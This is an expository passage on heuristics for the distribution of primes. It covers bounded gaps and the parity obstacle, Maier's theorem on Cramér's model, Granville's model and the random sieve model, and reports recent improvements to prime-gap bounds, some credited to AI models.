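The Riemann hypothesis wasn't an advance prediction of Cramér's model, because Riemann proposed it 77 years earlier. Their agreement is still some evidence for the model, which has no setting that Cramér could have tuned to produce it. A proof of the hypothesis wouldn't by itself settle whether infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. The hypothesis limits how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value, and a set could satisfy that limit without containing two members that differ by 2.

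### Bounded gaps and the parity obstacle

Nobody has yet proved the twin prime conjecture, which says that consecutive primes differ by 2 infinitely often, or the stronger Hardy–Littlewood conjecture. Mathematicians have proved that some fixed gap between consecutive primes occurs infinitely often, but nobody knew even this before 2013.

In 2013, Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes differ by at most 70 million. Within months, James Maynard lowered the bound to 600 by a different method, and in 2014 the Polymath project, an open collaboration, lowered it to 246. The next improvement came in August 2026, when Stadlmann (2026) proved a bound of 240 in *Bounded gaps between primes*. According to a newspaper interview with the statistician Weijie Su of OpenAI (韩 2026, *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*), the company Axiom Math announced 212 and Anthropic 188 on 3 September,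 and Su announced 186 on 4 September. The AI model GPT-6 Astra produced the proof of 186, which appears in OpenAI's *Improved short gaps between primes*. Su did not expect 186 to last, and a manuscript dated the same day, *Prime gaps at most 182* (2026), lowers the bound to 182. GPT-6 Astra also produced this manuscript, prompted by the mathematician Romyar Sharifi.

These proofs, from Maynard's onwards, share a plan:

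1. Choose k shifts that don't cover every remainder for any prime, so that the singular series isn't zero.
2. Give each n between x and 2x a weight that is never negative and is large when the numbers n + h₁, …, n + h_k have few small factors.
3. Show that the weighted average number of primes among these k numbers is more than 1. Some n must then give at least two primes.
4. Repeat for larger and larger x. Two primes then occur infinitely often within the span of the shifts.

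The record bound drops when someone gets the average above 1 with fewer shifts. The shortest suitable set of 50 shifts spans 246, the shortest set of 49 spans 240, and OpenAI's proof needs only 40, which span 186. Estimating the average requires knowing that primes spread evenly over the remainders for many values of q at once. The Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem of 1965 already proves this on average for q up to nearly √x, about the same range as the generalized Riemann hypothesis gives, so the November proof doesn't lower the bound by itself.

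The results support the heuristics but test them only weakly. For a suitable set of 40 shifts, the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture predicts that all 40 shifted numbers are prime at once infinitely often, and gives the rate. The theorem proves only that at least two are prime at once infinitely often, and it doesn't give a rate or identify which difference between primes recurs. The contrast is larger for three primes. The predicted span is 6, but Lewulis (2026), in *Clusters of primes revisited*, proves that infinitely many triples fit within a span of 31,140, and cites a newer preprint that lowers this to 20,370.

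Better calculation alone won't bring the bound down to 2, because of a limitation called the parity obstacle. Sieve methods mostly work from counts of how many numbers in a set are divisible by each d. The set of whole numbers with an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, includes 6 = 2 × 3 but not 8 = 2 × 2 × 2. About half of all whole numbers belong to this set, and for each d about one in d of its members is a multiple of d, just as among the whole numbers. But the set contains no primes, since a prime has one prime factor. Divisibility counts alone can't distinguish this set from the whole numbers, so an argument that uses only those counts can't prove that either set contains primes.

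Twin primes face a version of the same problem. Keeping only those n for which one of n and n + 2 has an even number of prime factors and the other an odd number removes every twin pair, yet number theorists expect the divisibility counts among the remaining n to look the same as before. No such removal is possible with three numbers, such as n, n + 2 and n + 6, because each has either an even or an odd number of prime factors, so two of the three must agree. The problem therefore does not rule out a sieve proof that two of the three are prime infinitely often. The Polymath project showed that prime gaps of at most 6 occur infinitely often, but only by assuming the generalized Elliott–Halberstam conjecture, a far stronger statement about even spread than anyone has proved. Su calls the remaining distance from 6 to 2 a structural difficulty.

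The obstacle also gives a precise example of what the Hardy–Littlewood heuristic assumes. The heuristic corrects only for divisibility. If n and n + 2 always differed in whether their number of prime factors is even or odd, every correction could stay the same, and the formula would predict infinitely many twin primes where there were none. The counts up to 10¹⁸ make such a relation very hard to believe, but the heuristic argument itself gives no reason to exclude one except that nobody knows of any.

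### A route through the zeros

A new way to derive the formula appeared in autumn 2026. It starts from the ratios conjecture of Brian Conrey, David Farmer and Martin Zirnbauer, which predicts averages of fractions built from values of ζ. The relevant case has two values of ζ in the numerator and two in the denominator, all taken at points close to the line where the zeros lie, and the average runs over a long stretch of that line.

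In *The Hardy–Littlewood asymptotic for prime pairs of fixed even difference*, Lee (2026) proves that a uniform version of this conjecture implies the full asymptotic formula for pairs of primes that differ by any fixed even number h. Differentiating the fraction gives a product of two copies of ζ′/ζ, whose expansion has a term of size log p for each power of p. When we multiply the two expansions, each pair of prime powers m and n contributes a wave whose frequency depends on the ratio m/n. For m and n of a fixed size, the frequency therefore depends on the difference m − n, and Lee averages with weights that pick out the difference h. One weight gives an upper bound on the number of prime pairs and another gives a lower bound, and both bounds converge to the Hardy–Littlewood value.

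Gou, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Landau's problems through ratios of L-functions*, extend the idea to all four problems that Landau listed in 1912. Assuming suitable ratios conjectures and Riemann hypotheses, they derive the predicted asymptotic formulas for Goldbach's conjecture, prime pairs, primes between consecutive squares and primes of the form n² + 1. If the ratios conjecture holds with the usual square-root error, the error in the prime pair formula, with each pair weighted by logarithms, is also about √x. This agrees with the scatter in the twin prime counts. The Riemann hypotheses needed for the first three problems are now theorems, so only the ratios conjectures remain unproved. The n² + 1 problem needs a Riemann hypothesis for a different family of functions, which the November proof doesn't cover.

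Deriving the twin prime conjecture from the ratios conjecture shows that the two are consistent, and it means that a proof of the ratios conjecture would also prove the twin prime conjecture, but it doesn't show that either is true. The two routes also aren't entirely separate. Number theorists arrive at the ratios conjecture by a recipe that drops many terms on the presumption that they cancel, and then computes the rest as a product over primes. The singular series comes out of that product. Implications in the opposite direction are much older. For example, a uniform version of the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture for pairs implies Hugh Montgomery's conjecture about the spacing of the zeros.

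The ratios conjecture adds some separate evidence, because people can compute zeros of ζ without counting prime pairs. Andrew Odlyzko's computations in the 1980s closely matched Montgomery's prediction. A relation between n and n + 2 that made the twin prime formula inaccurate would therefore probably show up in the zeros as well.

### Polynomials in place of whole numbers

Mathematicians have been able to supply the missing step for polynomials whose coefficients come from a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements, such as the remainders on division by 3. If the field has q elements, there are qⁿ polynomials of degree n with leading coefficient 1. Those that don't factor into polynomials of lower degree correspond to the primes, and they make up about one in n of the total. For q = 3 and n = 10, the estimate is 59,049/10, or about 5,905, and the exact number is 5,880.

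The argument for prime pairs carries over almost unchanged. We ask how often F and F + h are both prime, start from the independence estimate qⁿ/n², and correct it for divisibility by each prime polynomial. Will Sawin and Mark Shusterman had already proved the resulting formula for many fields. Without assuming any unproved conjecture, Gou and colleagues prove it for every fixed field with an odd number of elements above 10²⁰⁰, including fields with a prime number of elements, and also prove the counterpart of Goldbach's formula.

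With q that large, the divisibility corrections differ from 1 by only about one part in q. The theorem still confirms them, as well as the independence estimate, because its relative error shrinks roughly like q^(−n/24) as the degree n grows and eventually becomes far smaller than that difference. This holds for every nonzero h of degree less than n.

The proof relies on an especially even spread of the primes over remainders. It also relies on the fact that, for polynomials F without repeated factors, whether F has an even or odd number of prime factors is nearly unrelated to whether F + h has an even or odd number. The heuristic argument depends on assuming this second kind of fact, and the assumption was correct for polynomials. For whole numbers, the parity obstacle prevents a sieve from proving facts of this kind.

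This is probably the best evidence for the form of the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture, because it is a proof that the heuristic recipe gives the right answer on a large family of questions. However, it comes from a setting with better tools. André Weil proved the relevant Riemann hypothesis in the 1940s, and polynomials have derivatives, which have no good counterpart for whole numbers. Other heuristics about primes fail for polynomials, so success there isn't automatic.

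### Remembered successes

Christiano and colleagues surveyed open problems and judged that more than three quarters had a convincing heuristic argument. They warn against reading much into that figure. It also can't be used to estimate how often such arguments reach the right conclusion, because the survey includes only unsolved problems. A conjecture with a persuasive heuristic argument drops off the list once someone refutes it.

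This raises the worry that mathematicians remember the successes and quietly repair the failures. A fair test needs predictions made before anyone knew the answers, on questions that weren't chosen for being favourable. The Hardy–Littlewood formula does well by this standard. Its constants have been fixed since 1922, and most of the counts that test it are much more recent. It also applies to any set of shifts, so a sceptic can choose the test. Caldwell's counts for differences of 2, 6, 30 and 210 were all close to the predicted values, and the theorem about polynomials allows no selection of h.

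The record looks worse if we count first attempts. Sylvester's formula for Goldbach's problem had the wrong constant, and so did the one that Brun's argument leads to. Hardy and Littlewood discussed these failures in print, but someone who multiplies two probabilities, gets an absurd answer and then remembers a factor of 2 will publish only the corrected version. Nobody records how often this happens, so we can't judge from the published literature how reliable first attempts are.

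The record gives some evidence about how errors are found. A short count is enough to reveal a large error, as with consecutive primes. The error in Sylvester's constant was harder to find because the early tables supported it, and only a comparison with proved results revealed it. Maier likewise found the error in Cramér's model about short intervals by proving a theorem rather than by counting primes.

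## Why did Cramér's model fail for short intervals?

Maier found the error in intervals that start at x and have length (log x)^λ, for a fixed exponent λ. Near 10¹⁰⁰, log x is about 230, so λ = 3 gives intervals of about 12 million numbers. About one number in log x is prime, so each interval should contain about (log x)^(λ−1) primes, or about 53,000 here. Cramér's model predicts that for any λ above 2, every such interval contains close to the expected number once x is large enough. Maier proved that some intervals contain a fixed percentage too many and others a fixed percentage too few, however large x becomes.

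### Why number theorists believed the prediction

Suppose an interval is expected to contain m members of Cramér's random set. Because the draws are independent, the chance that the count differs from m by more than 1 percent is roughly e^(−m/20,000) or less. If λ is above 2, then m = (log x)^(λ−1) eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of log x, so this chance eventually falls below 1/x². The sum of 1/x² over all x is finite, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma the count differs from m by more than 1 percent in only finitely many intervals. The same reasoning works for any percentage. It fails for λ below 2, where the random set has infinitely many intervals with no members.

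Number theorists knew that the model was wrong about even numbers, but Pintz recalls that they expected such faults to affect only local questions, such as whether n and n + 2 are both prime, and not the number of primes in a longer interval. This was reasonable, because wherever an interval of 12 million numbers starts, half its members are even, a third are multiples of 3, and so on for each small prime, to within one number. It is hard to see how the starting point could affect the number of primes.

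Theorems pointed the same way. In 1943 Atle Selberg showed, assuming the Riemann hypothesis, that for λ above 2 almost all intervals of length (log x)^λ contain close to the expected number of primes. "Almost all" means that the share of starting points up to N that are exceptions tends to zero as N grows. The Riemann hypothesis is still unproven, so Selberg's result remains conditional.

Mathematicians had also proved results that hold for every interval, but only for much longer intervals. According to Soundararajan, Guido Hoheisel proved that all intervals of length x^θ near x contain close to the expected number of primes for some θ just below 1, and Martin Huxley later proved this for any θ above 7/12. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, it holds for any θ above 1/2. Near 10¹⁰⁰, that still requires intervals of more than 10⁵⁰ numbers.

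### What Maier proved

Pandey and Woo (2023), in *Small scale distribution of linear patterns of primes*, state the theorem as follows. Fix any λ above 1 and write H = (log x)^λ. Then, as x grows,

lim sup (π(x + H) − π(x)) / (H/log x) > 1 and lim inf (π(x + H) − π(x)) / (H/log x) < 1.

There is a positive number δ, which depends on λ but not on x, such that the interval from x to x + H contains at least 1 + δ times the expected number of primes for some arbitrarily large values of x, and at most 1 − δ times the expected number for others.

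The theorem conflicts with Cramér's model only for λ above 2, because the random set varies at least this much over shorter intervals. It doesn't conflict with Selberg's result, because "almost all" allows exceptions, as Granville and Lumley point out.

### One table, two counts

In his proof, Maier counts the primes in a table in two ways. The table has one row for each multiple of P between x and 2x, where P is the product of all the primes up to a chosen number z. Each row contains the h numbers that follow the multiple, so it is a short interval. The numbers in column j all leave remainder j when divided by P.

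If z = 5, then P = 2 × 3 × 5 = 30. Here are six rows of a table with h = 10. A dot stands for a multiple of 2, 3 or 5, and primes are in bold.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 + | 301 | · | · | · | · | · | **307** | · | · | · |
| 330 + | **331** | · | · | · | · | · | **337** | · | · | · |
| 360 + | 361 | · | · | · | · | · | **367** | · | · | · |
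| 390 + | 391 | · | · | · | · | · | **397** | · | · | · |
| 420 + | **421** | · | · | · | · | · | 427 | · | · | · |
| 450 + | 451 | · | · | · | · | · | **457** | · | · | · |

A column is open if j shares no prime factor with P. A full block of 30 columns has eight open ones: 1, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19, 23 and 29. At that rate the first ten columns would include 2.67 open ones, but they include only two, so these rows should have about 25 percent fewer primes than average. The 60 numbers in the table include 7 primes, compared with about 10 at a density of 1/log n.

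The general argument has three steps:

1. Count by columns. A column that isn't open contains no primes. Write φ(P) for the number of open columns in a full block of P. The primes between x and 2x spread almost evenly over the corresponding remainders, so each open column contains about x/(φ(P) log x) of them.
2. Count by rows. There are about x/P rows. If every row contained the expected h/log x primes, the table would contain xh/(P log x) in all.
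3. Compare the totals. They agree only if open columns are as common among the first h columns as in the full block, where their share is φ(P)/P.

The shares would match exactly if the rows were as long as the full block, but each of Maier's rows covers only a tiny part of it. For z = 100, P is about 2 × 10³⁶, while a row of length z² has 10,000 numbers.

Maier takes z to be a small fraction of log x. P is roughly e^z, so it is then a small power of x, and the length of a row, z^u, is roughly a constant times (log x)^u.

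The first step works only if primes spread evenly over the remainders even when P is this large. Maier could rely on a theorem of Gallagher's, but he had to choose z to avoid "exceptional zeros", hypothetical zeros of Dirichlet L-functions very close to 1 that would make the spread uneven. The proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that Rubinstein checked rules out these zeros and also makes the first step easy. If P is about x^(1/3), each open column contains roughly x^(2/3) primes, with an error of at most about √x.

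### How many columns are open?

Adding a multiple of P to j doesn't change which primes up to z divide it, so every row repeats the divisibility pattern of the numbers from 1 to h. The open columns are the numbers up to h that have no prime factor up to z.

The Buchstab function ω(u) gives their density. Among the numbers up to z^u, the share with no prime factor up to z is about ω(u)/log z for large z. In the full block, by Mertens' theorem, the share is about e^(−γ)/log z. Dividing one by the other shows that the average row contains

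e^γ ω(u)

times the expected number of primes. Cramér's prediction requires this factor to be 1.

For u between 1 and 2, ω(u) = 1/u. A number up to z² is too small to have two prime factors bigger than z, so the open columns, apart from 1, are primes, and by the prime number theorem there are about z^u/(u log z) of them. At u = 2 the factor is e^γ/2, or about 0.89, so the average row has 11 percent fewer primes than Cramér's model predicts. The factor 0.89 is the reciprocal of 1.123, the factor that came from sieving up to √n. Here the same error appears in a correctly calibrated model because the rows have the same pattern of divisibility by small primes as the smallest numbers.

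Beyond u = 2, products of two primes bigger than z also remain. The function continues by the rule that the derivative of uω(u) is ω(u − 1), which comes from sorting the remaining numbers by their smallest prime factor. For u between 2 and 3 this gives

ω(u) = (1 + log(u − 1))/u.

| u | ω(u) | e^γ ω(u) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.667 | 1.187 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.891 |
| 2.25 | 0.544 | 0.968 |
| 2.76 | 0.567 | 1.010 |
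| 3 | 0.564 | 1.005 |
| 3.47 | 0.561 | 0.999 |

The factor peaks near u = 2.76, where the average row has 1 percent too many primes, then dips to about 0.1 percent below 1. Its swings around 1 shrink very quickly, but it still takes values both above and below 1 on every interval of length 1 beyond u = 1.

These swings are enough to prove the theorem for any λ. If the rows average 1 percent too many primes, at least one row has a surplus of 1 percent or more. For λ = 2.1, the factor is 0.93, so some intervals of that length have at least 7 percent too few primes. Intervals with too many can be found by cutting rows with u = 2.76 into pieces of length (log x)^2.1. If a row has a 1 percent surplus, at least one of its pieces must have a surplus at least that large. The same method works for larger λ, with a larger u and a smaller percentage.

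### Why counting didn't reveal the error

The values of e^γ ω(u) are limits for large z, and at u = 2 the limit is slow to arrive.

| z | Numbers up to z² with no prime factor up to z | Number expected from the full block | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,205 | 1,203 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 78,331 | 80,965 | 0.97 |
| 10,000 | 5,760,227 | 6,088,000 | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 37,607,833,521 | 40,638,000,000 | 0.93 |
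| limit | | | 0.89 |

Even someone who knew exactly where to look would have found nothing wrong by testing z = 100, although P already has 37 digits for that z.

Detecting a surplus is even harder without knowing where to look, because among many intervals some will deviate widely by chance alone. For intervals of length (log x)^2.76 near x, the largest deviation expected under Cramér's model stays above 1 percent until x has nearly 200,000 digits. A 1 percent surplus would stand out as extreme only beyond that point.

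Granville and Lumley recorded the largest and smallest numbers of primes in short intervals for x up to 10¹². Their predictions for lengths around (log x)² allow for Maier's effect but overestimate the largest numbers by about 35 percent. They write that they do not know what conclusions to draw from the data.

### What the model left out

Cramér's model decides at random, independently for each number, whether it is prime. In the actual integers, the remainders left when an interval's starting point is divided by the small primes determine which numbers in the interval are divisible by none of those primes and so remain candidates. Two intervals of the same length can therefore contain different numbers of candidates, and each candidate has the same chance of being prime, which is higher than in Cramér's model.

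The share of open positions is close to φ(P)/P for a typical starting point, and its average over all starting points is exactly φ(P)/P. So the model's density is right, and so are the many predictions that depend only on averages. But when the starting point is a multiple of P, the small discrepancies for different primes add up instead of cancelling. The argument that each small prime removes the same share of any long interval, to within one number, was correct. However, an interval of length z² involves about z/log z primes, and errors of up to one number for each overlap between them can easily produce a discrepancy of 11 percent.

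Soundararajan has a version of the proof that shows exactly where independence fails. Let P be the product of only those primes between (log x)^0.9 and (log x)/100, and let the rows have length (log x)^θ, with θ between 2 and 2.7. For large x, the chances 1/p for these primes add up to about log(10/9), or 0.10536. If the chances were independent, a share of 0.9 of the columns would be open. To count the open columns directly, we start with all of them, subtract the multiples of each prime, and add back the multiples of each pair of primes, which we subtracted twice:

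1 − 0.10536 + 0.10536²/2 = 0.90019.

Under independence, we would next subtract a correction for numbers divisible by three of the primes, then add one for those divisible by four of them, and so on, until we reached 0.9. But a product of three of these primes is at least (log x)^2.7, which exceeds the length of the row, so no column number is divisible by three of them. The count therefore stops at 0.90019, about 0.02 percent above 0.9.

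If θ is between 2.7 and 3.6, three of the primes fit but not four. The count then stops one term later, at 0.899995, which is slightly too low. Whether the count is too high or too low depends on which correction is the last to fit in the row.

The regular spacing of multiples also affects ordinary intervals, but there it makes the number of primes vary less than Cramér's model predicts. Soundararajan uses the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture to estimate the variance of the number of primes in an interval of length h, for starting points up to N. The estimate is log(N/h)/log N times the variance in Cramér's model, or half of it when h = √N. When h is a fixed power of log N, the ratio tends to 1 as N grows, so at the lengths in Maier's theorem an ordinary interval behaves much as Cramér's model predicts.

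### How rare are the exceptions?

The rows in Maier's table start only at multiples of P. If P is about x^(1/3), about one integer in x^(1/3) starts a row, or one in about 2 × 10³³ near 10¹⁰⁰. Intervals that start nearby mostly overlap these rows, but counting them too still leaves a very small proportion. Pintz calls the exceptional intervals "a very thin subset" of all intervals of their length.

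Multiples of P may not be the most extreme starting points. For λ = 2, they give a deficit of 11 percent, but Granville and Lumley report that other starting points give a surplus of at least 1.5 percent. They suspect these two figures may be the true extremes for the effect of small primes at that length.

Rare exceptions matter when a result must hold for every interval rather than on average. *Faster enumeration of primes* (Harvey, 2026) gives an algorithm for listing all primes up to a bound, and its fastest version relies on an unproved conjecture about short intervals. Harvey designed it to return "FAIL" rather than a wrong list if the conjecture fails, and a "FAIL" would disprove the conjecture.

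Cramér's model also fails for intervals longer than a fixed power of log x. The model suggests that the number of primes in an interval of length h should be within about √h of its expected value, up to a factor that grows more slowly than any power of h. Granville and Soundararajan prove in *An uncertainty principle for arithmetic sequences* that this sometimes fails for lengths up to exp((log x)^(1/2−ε)), for any small positive ε, a bound that eventually exceeds every fixed power of log x. The deviations at these lengths are a shrinking percentage of the total, but they are still larger than the model predicts. Soundararajan thinks it safe to conjecture that the square-root prediction holds once h is at least a fixed power of x.

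Mathematicians could have raised the objection much earlier. Buchstab proved in 1937, one year after Cramér's paper, that numbers without small prime factors are irregular in this way. Pintz proves Maier's theorem by combining Buchstab's result with facts about primes in progressions that were known by 1918. He makes P much smaller compared with x, so the older facts suffice. A row of length (log x)^λ then corresponds to a larger u, and the deviations are smaller but still a fixed percentage.

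### Progressions and other sequences

John Friedlander and Andrew Granville adapted the table to arithmetic progressions in a series of papers that began in 1989 and continued with *Limitations to the equi-distribution of primes III* (Friedlander and Granville, 1992). A progression consists of the numbers that leave remainder a when divided by q. If a and q have no common factor, it should contain about π(x)/φ(q) primes up to x. When q is close to x, the progression has few members up to x, much like a short interval.

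Cramér's model predicts that primes are spread evenly among the residue classes coprime to q, for every q up to x/(log x)^A, if A is above 2. Friedlander and Granville proved that for every A there are large x and progressions, with q in this range, for which the number of primes differs from the prediction by a fixed percentage. The even-spread conjectures used in work on prime gaps therefore can't be extended to all q in this range. The result doesn't contradict the Elliott–Halberstam conjecture, because that conjecture concerns an average over q only up to x^(1−ε).

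The errors multiply when a pattern requires several primes. Pandey and Woo consider patterns such as four equally spaced primes, a, a + b, a + 2b and a + 3b, where a and b both vary over short intervals. If a pattern requires t primes, the average count in their version of the table is off by a factor of (e^γ ω(u))^t. At u = 2, a factor of 0.89 for one prime becomes 0.63 for four. Their theorem doesn't cover twin primes, because the argument starts from an overall count that nobody can prove in that case. They note that Thorne proved a counterpart of Maier's theorem for polynomials over finite fields, where mathematicians have proved the Hardy–Littlewood formula for pairs. A formula can therefore hold on average for fixed shifts even though Cramér's model fails for selected short intervals.

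The table alone shows only that the primes can't be evenly spread over both short intervals and progressions. Known results about progressions then imply that the primes are uneven over short intervals. Granville and Soundararajan call the conflict between the two kinds of evenness an uncertainty principle and extend it to many other sequences. They describe a set of whole numbers by a function g, where g(p)/p is the share of its members that are multiples of the prime p. For all whole numbers, g(p) = 1, and for the primes, g(p) is 0 in the limit. If g(p) never exceeds 1 and is far enough below 1 for enough small primes, the set must be irregular in short intervals or in progressions.

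Sums of two squares, such as 13 = 4 + 9, meet this condition. Antal Balog and Trevor Wooley had already found irregularities like Maier's among them, in intervals whose length is any fixed power of log x. The condition also covers every subset of the primes, so nobody can remove the irregularities by choosing which half of the primes to discard. If the remaining primes are evenly spread over short intervals, they will be unevenly spread in some arithmetic progressions.

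Granville and Soundararajan note that a randomly chosen subset of the whole numbers has, with probability 1, no irregularities of this kind. About 1/p of its members are multiples of each small prime p, so g(p) is close to 1 and there are no closed columns to create a mismatch between the two totals.

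## Which models replaced Cramér's, and what do they predict?

Cramér's model fails because it ignores divisibility by small primes. Number theorists have corrected this in two main ways. In 1995 Andrew Granville proposed removing the multiples of small primes exactly and choosing at random among the remaining numbers. Banks, Ford and Tao later made the sieving itself random. Both models reproduce the Hardy–Littlewood constants and irregularities like Maier's. They also suggest that the largest gaps between primes are longer than Cramér thought.

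### Sieve first, then draw

Granville's model deals with the numbers from x to 2x in three steps:

1. Choose a cutoff A somewhat smaller than log x.
2. Remove every number that has a prime factor up to A.
3. Put each remaining number n in the random set independently. Its probability is 1/log n, scaled up to make up for the numbers removed.

Near 10¹², log n is about 27.6, so we can take A = 23. Removing the multiples of the nine primes up to 23 leaves 16.4 percent of the numbers as candidates. Each candidate then enters the set with probability 0.221, which gives the same overall density as Cramér's model, where every number has a probability of 0.036.

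The model gets twin primes nearly right because n and n + 2 are both candidates exactly when neither is divisible by a prime up to 23. The multiplier is therefore the product of the Hardy–Littlewood corrections for those primes, which is 1.332. The product over all primes is 1.3203, so the model predicts about 0.9 percent too many pairs near 10¹². As x grows, the cutoff rises and the multiplier approaches the right value, but Banks and colleagues point out that the model's error shrinks far more slowly than the error of the Hardy–Littlewood formula for actual primes seems to.

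We could improve the fit by raising the cutoff. Pintz notes that a cutoff of 1 gives Cramér's model, while a cutoff of √x leaves only primes as candidates. Every candidate then enters the set with probability 1, so the model matches the primes perfectly, but only because we have already found them.

### Random remainders

In the random sieve model, we choose one of the p possible remainders for each prime p, uniformly at random and independently for each prime. We then remove n if it leaves the chosen remainder when divided by any prime up to about n^0.56, the cutoff that makes the density of the remaining numbers 1/log n. The ordinary sieve for primes is the same procedure with every remainder set to 0 and a cutoff of √n.

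Suppose we draw remainder 1 for the prime 2, remainder 2 for 3 and remainder 3 for 5, and remove every number that leaves one of these remainders when divided by the corresponding prime. From 1 to 30, this leaves 4, 6, 10, 12, 16, 22, 24 and 30. Adding 7 to each gives 11, 13, 17, 19, 23, 29, 31 and 37, which are all the numbers from 8 to 37 not divisible by 2, 3 or 5. By the Chinese remainder theorem, every draw has a shift that works this way, so choosing random remainders is equivalent to starting the usual pattern of divisibility at a random point.

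This explains why the model has the right constants for twin primes and other patterns. For each prime, the chance that n and n + 2 both survive the draw equals the chance found earlier that the prime divides neither number. The draws for different primes are independent, so multiplying these chances gives the Hardy–Littlewood multiplier times 1/(log n)². For n and n + 1 the chance is zero, since the draw for the prime 2 always removes one of them.

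Banks and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the number of twin pairs up to x in the random set matches the Hardy–Littlewood formula to within about √x. The same is true of longer patterns that don't have too many shifts. The number of members up to x also differs from the integral of 1/log t by at most √x times a power of log x, as the Riemann hypothesis implies for the primes.

The model was built to satisfy the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture, so these agreements aren't independent evidence for it. They do show that the conjecture can hold, with its small errors, for many patterns at once. The model is more informative about questions it wasn't designed to answer, such as the size of the largest gaps.

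### How long can a gap be?

In Cramér's model, the chance that c(log x)² consecutive numbers near x are all left out of the set is about x^(−c). If c is greater than 1, only finitely many such runs occur, which gives the largest gap of about (log x)² derived earlier.

Granville's model allows longer gaps. Let Q be the product of the primes up to A. In an interval of length about (log x)² that starts at a multiple of Q, candidates are 11 percent scarcer than usual, for the reason that Maier's table revealed. With fewer candidates there are fewer chances to hit a member, so the chance of an empty interval is about x^(−0.89c). Multiples of Q are rarer than whole numbers, but Q is smaller than any fixed power of x, so there are still nearly enough of them. Empty intervals keep occurring as long as 0.89c is below 1, which gives gaps of at least

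1.1229 (log x)².

The constant is 2e^(−γ), the factor that came from sieving up to √n.

This is only a lower bound, because some other starting point might have even fewer candidates. Banks and colleagues reduce finding the minimum to a problem about sieving an interval. They start with the numbers from 0 to y, choose one remainder for each prime up to √(y/log y), and remove every number that has that remainder when divided by the prime. The problem is to choose the remainders so that as few numbers as possible are left.

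Removing multiples doesn't always leave the fewest numbers. Removing the multiples of 2, 3 and 5 from the numbers 1 to 9 leaves 1 and 7. If we instead remove the odd numbers, those that leave remainder 2 on division by 3, and those that leave remainder 4 on division by 5, only 6 remains.

Removing multiples from a long interval of length y leaves about y/log y numbers. Many number theorists believe that no other choice of what to remove leaves significantly fewer, but nobody has proved it, and the best proved lower bound is smaller by a factor of about log y/(4 log log y). If the belief is correct, the largest gap in the random sieve model is about 1.1229 (log x)², as in Granville's model. If it is wrong, the largest gap could be longer by a factor of up to about log log x/(2 log log log x), which grows without limit but extremely slowly.

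Banks and colleagues also showed that if exceptional zeros of Dirichlet L-functions existed, the largest gaps in the random set would sometimes exceed any fixed multiple of (log x)². A proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis would rule out such zeros but wouldn't solve the sieving problem.

The prediction of gaps close to this size doesn't depend on the details of a random model. If the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture holds with small enough errors for all sets of up to about log x/log log x shifts, then there are gaps of at least a constant times (log x)²/log log x. A version of the conjecture for averages over still larger sets of shifts would remove the log log x from this bound.

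### The record gaps

Apart from the first few primes, the gap closest to (log p)² in tables up to 10¹⁸ has length 1,132, which is 92 percent of (log p)². *Frangible prime gaps* reports a longer gap of 1,220, but it is only 80 percent of its own (log p)².

| Prime p before the gap | Length | (log p)² | (log p)(log p − log log p) | 1.1229 (log p)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,693,182,318,746,371 | 1,132 | 1,230 | 1,105 | 1,381 |
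| 80,873,624,627,234,849 | 1,220 | 1,516 | 1,373 | 1,702 |

(The second gap is the longest that *Frangible prime gaps* (2026) found in the range it covers.)

Even Cramér's random set would usually fall short of (log x)² at this size, so these figures are little evidence against the larger constant. That set has about x/log x gaps up to x, and the longest is typically near (log x)(log x − log log x). At 10¹⁸ this is 9 percent below (log x)², and chance moves the longest gap by about 50 in either direction. Cadwell proposed the same formula for the primes, and it fits the tables well.

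The extra 12 percent in Granville's model would not be visible in the published tables in any case. It depends on a shortage of candidates just after multiples of Q, which develops slowly as z grows. In the counts given earlier for intervals of length z², the shortage was zero at z = 100 and 3 percent at z = 1,000, compared with 11 percent in the limit. For the largest gaps, z is roughly log x, so z = 100 corresponds to numbers with 44 digits and z = 1,000 to numbers with 435. The tables stop at 4 × 10¹⁸, which has 19 digits, so extending them a little would not settle the constant.

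### What mathematicians have proved about long gaps

Cramér showed that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, gaps between primes near x are at most a constant times √x log x. The hypothesis is still unproven, and even this conditional bound is far weaker than what the random models predict. At 10¹⁸, √x log x is about 41 billion, while the models predict a largest gap of less than 2,000.

Lower bounds come from constructing long runs of composite numbers. In the example above, our choice of remainders for 2, 3 and 5 removed every number from 1 to 9 except 6. We can use the prime 7 to remove 6. By the Chinese remainder theorem, there is then a number n such that, for each i from 1 to 9, n + i is divisible by a prime that removed i. One such n is 211, and the numbers from 212 to 220 are all composite, including 217 = 7 × 31.

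If the primes up to z can remove every number from 1 to y, then there is a prime gap of at least y among numbers of size about e^z. The average gap at that size is about z, so this gap is longer than average if y is larger than z. The classical method uses the smaller primes to remove most of the interval, and then uses each of the larger primes to remove one remaining number.

*A Tyro's Approach to the Tilted Sieve* (Freiberg, 2026) traces the improvements since Robert Rankin's 1938 bound. In the table, L₂ is log log X, L₃ is log L₂ and L₄ is log L₃. Each entry is a lower bound up to a constant factor.

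| Year | Who proved it | Largest gap up to X is at least about |
|---|---|---|
| 1938 | Rankin | log X × L₂L₄/L₃² |
| 2014 | Ford, Green, Konyagin, Maynard and Tao | log X × L₂L₄/L₃ |
| 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | log X × L₂/L₄ |
| 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | log X × L₂²L₄/L₃² |

For more than seventy years after Rankin, mathematicians improved only the constant in his bound. In 2014, Ford, Green, Konyagin, Maynard and Tao found a way to use each larger prime to remove many of the numbers left by the smaller primes, instead of one or two.

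GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, changed the first stage by choosing the remainders for the smaller primes at random, with a bias towards 0. This can leave more survivors than the classical method, but it gives good control over which composite numbers survive together, so a single larger prime can remove a whole group. Freiberg worked with GPT-6 Astra on a simpler version, which beats Rankin's bound using only elementary probability and two classical theorems about primes. The proof uses random remainders because, if few enough numbers survive on average, at least one choice of remainders leaves that few.

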